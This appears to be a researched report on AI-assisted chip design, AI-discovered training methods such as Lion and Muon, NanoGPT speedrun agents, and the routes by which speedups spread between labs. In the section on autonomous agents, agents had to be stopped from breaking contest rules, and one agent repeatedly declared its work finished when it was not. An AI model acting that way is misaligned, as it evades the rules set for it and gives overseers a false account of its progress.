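Poor training is unlikely to explain these results. On Ariane, the only 7-nanometre design Google has published, the San Diego team's AlphaChip run had a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's files. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. The cost is the negative of the score, with different weights, so lower is better.

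Pre-training mattered less than Google's researchers had argued, except on a large design. On a single copy of Ariane, the San Diego team found that AlphaChip learned about as quickly without it. When they joined four copies into a design with 532 macros, training from scratch failed in all three attempts, while the pre-trained model produced a good layout after 189 hours. Annealing found a slightly better one in 10 hours.

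In the updated test, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether AlphaChip's quick score predicts the quality of the finished chip. They ranked 30 good layouts by score and by final results. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing. In response to a similar finding in 2023, Goldie and colleagues had said that a weak signal can still be useful in training.

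The new test supported Google on one point. The San Diego team got very similar results with and without a rough starting layout made by commercial software, which critics had suspected gave AlphaChip an advantage.

No outsider has tested AlphaChip the way Google uses it, with pre-training on many of a company's own related blocks. Google's model was pre-trained on TPU blocks, not on processors like BlackParrot. Cheng and colleagues did their own pre-training on mirrored, shifted or smaller versions of the test design, and got worse results than with Google's model. The test therefore does not rule out an advantage on TPUs. Google's chip engineers chose AlphaChip's layouts for 25 Trillium blocks, though Goldie and colleagues say that winning the engineers' trust took a long time. But another lab that downloads AlphaChip has no good evidence that it will outperform the lab's existing tools.

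### Why the released method spread slowly

Google released most of AlphaChip's code between January and July 2022, supplying two functions only as ready-to-run programs, and added the pre-trained model in 2024. The best-known outside user is MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* quotes MediaTek as saying it extended the technique and combined it with "the industry's best practices". Google adds that this sped up development and improved power, performance and area, but neither company gives figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*, both companies use AlphaChip for a limited set of blocks, and people still do most of the layout work.

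Learning-based placement spread faster among researchers. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists eight such methods published between 2021 and 2024, including AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues note that most such studies use old contest designs and do not report power or timing after the wires are in place.

One obstacle is a lack of training data. Google recommends pre-training on a company's own blocks, but it released only the trained network, not the 20 TPU blocks used to train it. Chip companies keep modern designs secret, and Goldie and colleagues know of no open test designs for the newest manufacturing processes. A lab designing its first chip can't build a good training set because it lacks the long series of similar chips that a company like Google has.

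Computing power is a smaller obstacle for an AI lab than for a university. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, a 64-hour AlphaChip run on one version of BlackParrot would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. Even the larger sum is trivial next to the cost of designing a chip, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

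AlphaChip also takes skill to run. Cheng and colleagues found that training could succeed once and fail the next time on the same machine with the same settings. The people who built the system have some of the missing know-how, and two of them, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since left Google to found a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence.

Chip designers already have alternatives to AlphaChip's free code. Cadence and Synopsys sell AI-assisted tools with technical support, and Cadence's placement tool did better than AlphaChip in most of the San Diego comparisons. A company will not risk an expensive chip on free code unless the code offers a clear advantage over these tools.

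### AI-designed arithmetic circuits

A layout sets where parts go, while a circuit design sets how logic gates carry out an operation. Nvidia's PrefixRL designs circuits such as adders, which add binary numbers.

The slow part of addition is the carry. Each position needs to know whether the positions below it produce a carry, just as the last digit of 999 + 1 affects all the others. For any group of neighbouring positions, let G mean that the group produces a carry by itself and P that it passes on a carry from below. If a lower group has the values G′ and P′, the two groups together have

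- G or (P and G′) for producing a carry
- P and P′ for passing one on

The circuit can combine neighbouring groups in any way. For 64 positions, a chain that adds one position at a time takes 63 steps to find the last carry. A tree that joins pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes six, but it needs more gates and wires to give every position its carry. A vast number of designs fall between these extremes, with different sizes and delays.

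PrefixRL searches this space by adding or removing one combining step at a time. After each change, a program repairs the design so that it still adds correctly. Commercial-style design software then turns it into a detailed circuit and measures its area and delay. Any improvement counts as a reward. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 64-bit adder that is 25% smaller than a leading commercial tool's, with the same delay. Training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU hours, with 256 ordinary processors supporting each GPU. A lab with 100,000 comparable GPUs could supply those GPU hours in about 20 minutes.

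NVIDIA confirms that Hopper has "nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits". Instances are copies, so the number of different designs may be much smaller. The company does not report how much area these circuits occupy or how much faster they make the GPU. For example, if they replaced circuits that took up 4% of the chip and were 25% smaller, they would save 1% of the chip's area.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, described PrefixRL's circuits as "bizarre" and 20% to 30% better than human designs, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Another Nvidia system, NVCell, mainly saves engineering time. Nvidia has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells for each new manufacturing process. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*, this used to take eight people about ten months, and NVCell does it overnight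 on a single GPU.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to a TPU was much smaller. Google's researchers gave it the Verilog code (a text description of the hardware) for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit. It removed some unnecessary bits, and TPU engineers checked that the circuit still worked. The AlphaEvolve white paper adds that the software for turning Verilog into gates independently found the same saving. The change may have made the source code tidier, but the finished chip would probably have been the same without it.

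Google DeepMind said that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of the chips. He did not say what the circuit does or how much it saves, so outsiders cannot tell whether it matters more than the earlier change.

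### What a competitor can copy, and when

AlphaChip's method is public, and any company can run the code on its own blocks. A finished layout is much harder to reuse because it gives positions for the macros of one block in one manufacturing process. A competitor with different macros would have to start again, as Google itself does with the blocks of each new TPU.

An adder design spreads more easily because almost every processor adds numbers. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained their system with open-source software and an open library of standard cells. The resulting adders were also smaller and faster than those from a commercial tool when both used an industrial library. A competitor could therefore reuse a published design or repeat the search for its own manufacturing process.

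A lab that buys or rents the finished chip gets all these improvements without learning how any of them work. Nvidia sells its GPUs to competing labs and Google rents out TPUs, so a lab that is behind may never need AlphaChip or PrefixRL.

All of these routes are slower than sharing software. Google sent Trillium to the factory in October 2022 and announced it in May 2024, 19 months later. That period excludes the earlier design work and the time needed afterwards to fill data centres with the chips. In November 2026 Google announced two more TPUs, the 8tx and the 8i Max, which it plans to launch in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*). Google also reportedly has a project to build a Gemini model directly into silicon by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *Google Frozen chip*).

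If a follower had started with AlphaChip's code in July 2022, finished a chip design in a year and then taken 19 months to get from design to announcement, as Trillium did, it could have announced its chip in February 2025. Google had already put 25 AlphaChip layouts into two TPUs by July 2022, and it added 25 more three months later.

Because of these delays, faster design may be worth more than shorter wires. Replacing a v5e with a Trillium one month earlier gives a lab the equivalent of 3.7 more months of v5e computing at peak speed. A 1% improvement in Trillium's speed would take more than six years to provide as much. Google says AlphaChip shortens the design cycle, but not by how many months. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI, with help from AI, developed its own AI chip, Jalapeño, in half the typical time. A lab that designs chips this quickly must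 still wait for them to be manufactured.

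## AI-found improvements to training methods

A new chip takes years to reach a data centre, but a lab can use a better training method in its next run by changing some code. AI systems have found many small improvements to training methods. They usually test changes on models with about a hundred million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, because each experiment then takes minutes. It is often unclear how much of the gain remains at full size.

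### What can change

A training run consists of many steps. At each step the computer reads a batch of text, predicts every next token and measures the error. It then calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. Researchers can improve several parts of this process:

- the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters
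- the architecture, meaning the model's layers and the connections between them
- the order of the data, for example by starting each batch at the beginning of a document
- the schedule, which sets how the learning rate (the size of the changes) and the batch size vary during the run

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the training time saved on one small model in 2025. Ten changes to the method saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes, such as a faster attention kernel, saved about 9. Varying the batch size saved 4 seconds, aligning batches with documents saved 3, and dropping one layer saved 1.5.

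### Lion and Muon

The optimizer Lion is an early example of an AI-found training method. Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google describe it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They wrote AdamW, the standard optimizer, as a short program and used an evolutionary search to make random edits to it. The search trained small models with each new version and kept the versions that worked best. Versions that did well on small models often did poorly on larger ones, so the researchers retested them on bigger tasks and then simplified the best program.

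AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Lion keeps only the first. If m is that average and g is the new gradient, Lion calculates

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

and looks only at the sign of c. It lowers the parameter by a fixed amount if c is positive and raises it by the same amount if c is negative. (Like AdamW, it also shrinks all parameters slightly.) Dropping the second average saves 2 terabytes of memory for a model with 500 billion parameters, if the lab stores it as 32-bit numbers.

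The Lion paper reported that some image models needed up to five times less compute with Lion than with AdamW, while language models did about as well or somewhat better. Google published the code, so others could test it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford compared optimizers, tuning AdamW as carefully as its rivals, and found that Lion roughly matched AdamW on language models but did not beat it.

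The fastest optimizers in the Stanford comparison treat each weight matrix as a whole. The best known is Muon, which people developed in 2024. A proposed change to a weight matrix is a mixture of separate patterns, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the weak patterns also count. It scales the matrix down and then applies the same formula five times. Each round changes a pattern's strength s to

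3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A pattern that starts with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77, so a fivefold difference shrinks to less than 10%. The computer applies the formula to the whole matrix with ordinary matrix products, which avoids the slow step of separating the patterns. Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, which reproduces documentation by Muon's developers, reports that a small model learned about 1.5 times as much per token with Muon as with Adam, and that Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

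The Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have since used Muon to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. An AI search produced Lion, but people developed its most prominent successor, Muon. Much of the recent work by AI agents consists of variations on Muon.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

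Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. By Amdahl's law, making a job 52 times as fast requires removing or speeding up parts that took at least 98% of the original time. A large lab's training code doesn't have that much room for improvement. If its chips already do useful work at 40% of their peak speed, better code for the same calculation can make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

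The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. In less than a year, Claude's result went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a day to far above it. However, someone with several weeks might get well past 4. The task also suits an AI agent better than open-ended research does, because the goal is set in advance and feedback is quick.

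### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can check progress on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, because every record comes with its code. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its validation loss, a measure of error on text kept out of training, falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8%. The rules in November 2024 allowed at most 124 million active parameters per token and no changes to the data apart from batch size.

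The first run took 45 minutes in May 2024. By November 2024, contestants had cut the time to 7.8 minutes and the training data from 10 billion tokens to 1.7 billion. The time per token had hardly changed, so the whole gain came from the model learning more from each token.

METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the record time had fallen to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted by a factor of 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun by a factor of 1.6. One contestant got a 30% speedup largely by switching to a new attention library.

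Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time before and after each record:

| Agent | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better use of several chips, changes to connections between layers | 159.4 s | 157.5 s |
| Locus | A kernel that merges steps in calculating the loss | 106.9 s | 105.9 s |
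| Aster | Better memory access in kernels | 92.1 s | 91.7 s |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, short texts first | 91.0 s | 89.8 s |

Together, the four cut the running time by about 4%. METR judged none of them to be a deep idea, but it says the same of most recent human records. Station's agent also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. No one has disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. METR (2026) notes that reports of such contributions favour successes, which makes the contributions hard to compare with human effort.

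In June 2026 the company Recursive used AI to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post on Backlist (2026). Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds with no record at 77.34, so it is unclear whether Recursive was officially credited.

### Records that use stored text

After the record reached 67.56 seconds, two much larger reductions followed. The first brought it to 39.9 seconds through many changes, including a table of 84.6 million rows indexed by short sequences of tokens. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026, a larger reduction than all the previous records since January 2025 combined.

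Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. For example, it can list "bleed" after "If you prick us, do we not". The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The hints work best on passages that occur only a few times in the table's source text. On several such passages, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss fell to between 0.03 and 0.19, or a typical probability of 83% to 97%. However, most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

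These records change what the speedrun measures. In 2024 contestants had to make a small network learn faster from limited text. Brunborg's table covers about 22 times as many tokens as the whole November 2024 training run, and the network no longer has to store what it can look up. The 400-fold speedup since May 2024 therefore does not mean networks learn 400 times as efficiently.

Looking things up in a table may still be useful in practice. But a lab that trained a large model this way would have to keep the table available whenever the model runs, because the model would have learned to rely on it. The benefit might also be smaller for a large model, which memorizes more of its training text.

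### Autonomous agents on the optimizer track

A newer version of the speedrun avoids this problem by keeping the model architecture and the data fixed. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the starting values and related settings, and they compete to reach the target in the fewest steps. Running time does not count, so a method that makes each step slower can win without saving any compute.

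The AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents on this track for two weeks, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. Its paper *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours.

The agents had a lot of human help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart the agents or stop them from breaking the rules. Claude kept declaring the work finished and was idle for about 22 hours in the first session. Both agents could read other contestants' submissions, and Claude's best entry builds on Contra-Muon, a human-designed variant of Muon. In one phase the researchers required original ideas, and neither agent improved on the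 baseline.

By August 2026, agents could do much more alone. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the same track, this time without internet access. Each agent had eight H200s, the training script and instructions to continue without asking for help. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starts and get an average loss below 3.27859. This threshold limited the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

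| Entry | Steps to reach the target | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,290 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Human record (claimed) | 2,600 | 100% |

After almost nine days of work, Fable 5 had cut the number of steps by 17% from the starting point. It had eight chips, so it used at most about 1,700 chip hours, an eighth of what the two agents had used in May. The researchers restarted some failed runs and continued only the most promising ones, but they did not supply ideas. The agents may have known some of the methods from training, and the human contestants may have used AI, so the table does not cleanly separate human and AI results.

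None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most came up with similar ideas, but the strongest agents tested them more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under earlier settings. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together.

One experiment by Kimi K3 shows why such ideas need testing in real training runs. Muon's formula makes the strengths of different patterns only roughly equal, so the agent searched for coefficients that would bring them all very close to 1. The new coefficients looked far better in a numerical test, but using them in training raised the loss slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895.

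### From small models to large ones

A long search can save more compute than it uses if its result carries over to a large model. The two agents in May used about 14,000 chip hours to beat the human entry by 2%. If that improvement cut compute by 2% at any scale, a lab would save as many chip hours as the search used in a training run of 700,000 chip hours. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took nearly 2.8 million. However, Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun scale up or would be useful in real training.

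*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab divided past algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help both small and larger models. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only when a lot of compute is used.

The team tested several advances on a model with about 165 million parameters and measured their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the model would need to reach the same loss without the advance. Three compute-independent advances (layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) had a combined gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, had a gain of 1 in training, meaning no benefit. The team estimated from earlier studies that the transformer has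 a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale, and it attributes perhaps 99% of all historical progress to compute-dependent advances.

The experiments support only part of this conclusion. The team tested a single model size, so it had to rely on other studies to decide which advances depend on scale. It also found very few large compute-dependent advances apart from the transformer and its derivatives. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that labs can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have.

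If XLab is right, an agent that tests methods only on small models will miss the most valuable ones, because they would look useless at that size. It may also select tricks that help only small models. A lab can filter out those tricks by testing the agent's selections on larger models, as Google did with Lion, but the methods that the agent has already rejected don't get this second test.

Speedrun methods have carried over to somewhat larger models, but with a smaller gain. In October 2024 the speedrun's organizers used the then-current version to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 for the baseline, or about 2.5 times less. On the original small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The two tests measured success differently, so the decline is only approximate.

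Estimates of Muon's speedup over AdamW differ. In the Stanford comparison, the speedup of the best matrix-based optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. They first had to add a term that keeps the parameters small and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. The difference between speedups of 1.1 and 2 is probably partly due to how well each team tuned AdamW.

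Public tests of agent-found methods on large models are rare. Anthropic reported one in April 2026, though it concerned AI safety rather than speed. Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents' result was on small models, and their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale ones.

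### What a follower needs

A follower can download every speedrun record and read a description of what changed. The code for Muon or Lion fits on a page. Testing whether a method helps the follower's own models takes much more work than getting the code.

Suppose a lab tests a method by training one model with it and one without it at 0.1% of the compute planned for the final run, then another pair at 1%. The four tests use 2.2% of that compute. If the method saves 2% on the final run, the lab saves compute overall only if it uses the method again. It can reduce the compute needed per method by comparing several methods with the same baseline. For a follower with little compute, a 1% test may also be too small to show whether the gain persists at the leader's scale.

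The follower must retune other settings too. Lion, for example, needs a learning rate three to ten times lower than AdamW's, so a lab that switched to Lion without lowering the rate might conclude that Lion doesn't work. Prime Intellect's agents made this kind of mistake in May, when they rejected new optimizers without first adjusting the learning rate.

Some gains depend on the training data. One speedrun record saved half a second by tightening a limit on documents per batch to match FineWeb, the collection of web pages contestants train on. A lab with much shorter documents could not use the same limit. Brunborg's hints likewise help only if the text the model must predict resembles the text in the table.

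Other improvements depend on the hardware and the software that divides work among chips. One speedrun record in 2026 cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, partly by moving more of the calculation to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that older chips such as Nvidia's A100 do not support. Muon needs the whole update for a weight matrix, but large labs often split each matrix among many chips, which then have to exchange the pieces or share out the matrices so that each chip handles complete ones. The speedrun's contestants faced a small version of this problem in October 2024, when dividing Muon's work among their eight chips cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. A lab adopting Muon on thousands of chips has to write and test its own version before it can tell how much of the advantage remains.

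## The routes by which a speedup reaches other labs

A speedup can reach a competing lab through published papers and code, an update from a supplier, rented chips or a newly hired engineer. A lab can also find the same improvement by itself. Depending on the route, this can take anywhere from days to years.

### Published code

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, found faster routines for sorting short lists. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes how it built programs from a processor's most basic instructions, adding one per turn and earning a reward if the resulting program sorted its test lists correctly and quickly. One routine computed the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev could leave C out and save an instruction.

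AlphaDev's new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. DeepMind's engineers translated them into C++ and contributed them to LLVM's standard library, which millions of developers use. The library already contained the code when Mankowitz and his colleagues (2023) described the work in *Nature*. A competitor could get the speedup by updating its software, without reading the paper. AlphaDev also sped up part of a common hashing function (a way of storing and finding data) by 30%, and DeepMind released that code in another open library, Abseil.

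AI labs gain little from either change because training a model involves little sorting or hashing. If a job spent 1% of its time sorting very long lists, the new routines would cut its total time by less than 0.02%.

AI-written kernels can also spread through open-source software. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an agent whose kernels have gone into SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running language models. Any lab that uses those programs can benefit without having its own agent.

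A competitor can also improve on published code. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, built on the design of FlashAttention-4, the open-source attention kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two of them work at Meta and the third at Colfax Research. One of their changes concerns softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. The weight of a score s is

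e^(s − m) / (sum of e^(s − m) over all the scores).

In exact arithmetic, any value of m gives the same weights. The usual kernel sets m to the largest score so far, which keeps the exponentials from becoming too large. When a larger score arrives, it may have to rescale its running result. The new kernel keeps m fixed and avoids most of that rescaling. Across 24 tests, it processed 7.3% more data per second than FlashAttention-4 on average, although it was 1.5% slower at one type of calculation.

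### Open copies of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 with a white paper that explained the method, but did not release the system. Six days later, Asankhaya Sharma released an open-source version, described in *OpenEvolve* (2025). He tested it on one of the white paper's problems, fitting 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.635. OpenEvolve started with a program that scored about 1.87 and reached about 2.32 after 100 generations. Sharma then changed the instructions to suggest optimization techniques, and OpenEvolve reached 2.634.

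Other copies soon did slightly better than AlphaEvolve. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) of the Japanese company Sakana AI beat its circle packing after trying only 150 programs. Sakana AI released the code. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt contained expert hints and the record to beat. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve with this prompt and reached the same result in all three runs, but they reached it in only one of three runs with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

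Gideoni and his co-authors also tested two much simpler methods. In the first, they had a language model write many programs and kept the best one. In the second, they did this in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that worked. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five problems from a partly different set of nine. On circle packing, it passed AlphaEvolve's result for about $6 using a small open-weight model, compared with about $35 using Google's Gemini models.

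| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Second simple method, $20 | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Spacing 16 points evenly (lower is better) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, a problem in analysis (higher is better) | 0.8962, later 0.9610 | 0.8955 | 0.8795 | 0.9011 |
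| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | Not tested |

On the first two problems, all the systems seem to have reached nearly the best possible result, since their scores differ by less than 0.01%. The copies did much worse on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the table doesn't show which search method is best.

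None of these problems concerns AI hardware or software. A lab would need the kernel, the same type of TPU and realistic input shapes to repeat AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, and an open copy of AlphaEvolve includes none of these. The copies can still find other AI-specific speedups. For example, ShinkaEvolve produced a new training rule that helps spread work evenly among the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of them.

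*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) tests an open method on GPU kernels and mathematics problems. The system makes 512 attempts at a problem, trains the language model on the results and repeats this 50 times. An attempt's weight in training grows exponentially with its score, so one excellent attempt can outweigh many average ones. The system wrote a kernel for a calculation used in protein-structure models that ran about twice as fast as the best human contest entry on Nvidia's A100 and 1.18 times as fast on the H100. It also improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and a typical run cost about $500.

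A paper without code can leave out what a competitor most needs to know. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) notes that Meta has not released the code for its kernel-writing agent. Meta's paper also has no tests that remove one component at a time, so outsiders can't tell which parts are worth copying.

### Suppliers and shared libraries

A chip maker can speed up its customers' work without publishing how. Nvidia's cuDNN library contains ready-made kernels for neural networks, including closed-source ones for attention. Nvidia reports that using cuDNN's attention kernel made a fine-tuning run (extra training of a finished model) 1.11 times as fast, or 1.15 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. A lab can get such a speedup by installing the library, without understanding the code.

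FlashAttention, which people rather than AI developed, shows how quickly a good kernel can become standard. The researcher Tri Dao started from an open-source Nvidia kernel that combined the steps of attention, and he and his colleagues published FlashAttention in May 2022. In June it achieved the fastest training of the language model BERT on cloud computers in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In March 2023, ten months after the paper, PyTorch included FlashAttention in version 2.0. In a test described in PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models*, the new version cut the time for each batch of training data by 21%, from about 143 to 113 milliseconds.

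AI agents can shorten the search for better kernels. Experts had spent months optimizing cuDNN's attention kernel and FlashAttention-4 for Blackwell chips. Nvidia's agent, described in *AVO*, worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. Its best kernel was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN's and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent then adapted it to another common form of attention in about 30 minutes.

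If Nvidia added this kernel to cuDNN, all its customers could use it at about the same time. A lab that used cuDNN and spent 20% of its training time on attention would save at most about 0.7% of its total training time. A lab that trained only on TPUs would save nothing, and a lab with its own faster kernels might not save anything either. Customers would have to wait for Nvidia to test and release the code, which could take longer than the seven-day search.

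### Rented chips and rented search

Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Rented chips come with their AI-designed circuits and layouts, but not necessarily with Google's software improvements. Google can keep a kernel for Gemini to itself or include it in the software it gives customers. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers computing capacity for Google, and customers benefit only if Google lowers its prices or rents out more capacity.

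Companies can also rent the search tool. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, about seven months after announcing it. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) invited companies to apply through a Google representative but did not say whether a competing AI lab could join.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind could name several customers with large speedups. Klarna doubled its training speed, and the software company Schrödinger got a roughly fourfold speedup in both training and using models that predict the forces between atoms. Google DeepMind does not say how well optimized the original programs were.

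None of the customers Google DeepMind names is a leading AI lab. A leading lab might not want to run its best kernels through a competitor's service, but it could use one of the open copies with its own model on its own computers.

### People who change jobs

Papers and code often leave out practical knowledge, such as which ideas failed and how to fix a training run that goes wrong. An engineer who changes jobs takes much of this knowledge along, as two of AlphaChip's creators did when they left Google.

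Experience can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines how language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 spread between 2020 and 2022. He estimates that an organization with about $10 million for computing could have reproduced GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With $2 million, it would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had, because it could not have afforded many mistakes.

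People can also pass on knowledge without changing jobs. Jay Shah of Colfax Research was first author on the FlashAttention-3 paper in 2024, and two years later he worked with Meta's engineers on their faster attention kernel.

Most non-compete agreements are void in California, where many AI companies are based, so employees there can usually join a competitor. However, employees who take a former employer's code can face a trade secret lawsuit. It is hard to measure how many speedups spread through hiring, since companies seldom disclose what new employees taught them.

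### Independent rediscovery

A lab that never hears about a speedup may still find it. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 models matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems. The models could not have memorized AlphaEvolve's answers, because their training data ended in January 2025, four months before Google announced it.

AlphaEvolve's publication did give the researchers one advantage, since they knew which problems to try and how to set them up. The setup can matter more than the search. On one problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers wrote the problem in a more flexible form, all the methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large. A competitor may therefore take much longer to repeat a secret discovery if it doesn't know which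 problem to try or how to set it up.

Labs already know that attention is one of the parts of AI training worth improving. In 2026 at least three groups sped it up on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's agent changed how the kernel uses registers (the chip's fastest storage) and how it schedules its work, while a group from Meta and Colfax changed the softmax calculation. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a third effort, in which an agent called KernelSeek started with a slow kernel and could not use Nvidia's libraries. Overall, its final kernel was 1.07 times as fast as the fastest existing kernel for each test case, although it was faster in only 63 of 124 cases.

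These groups were not fully independent, since Nvidia's agent could read the code for FlashAttention-4 and the Meta and Colfax group followed its design. Still, their results suggest that a competitor can match a speedup without finding the same trick.

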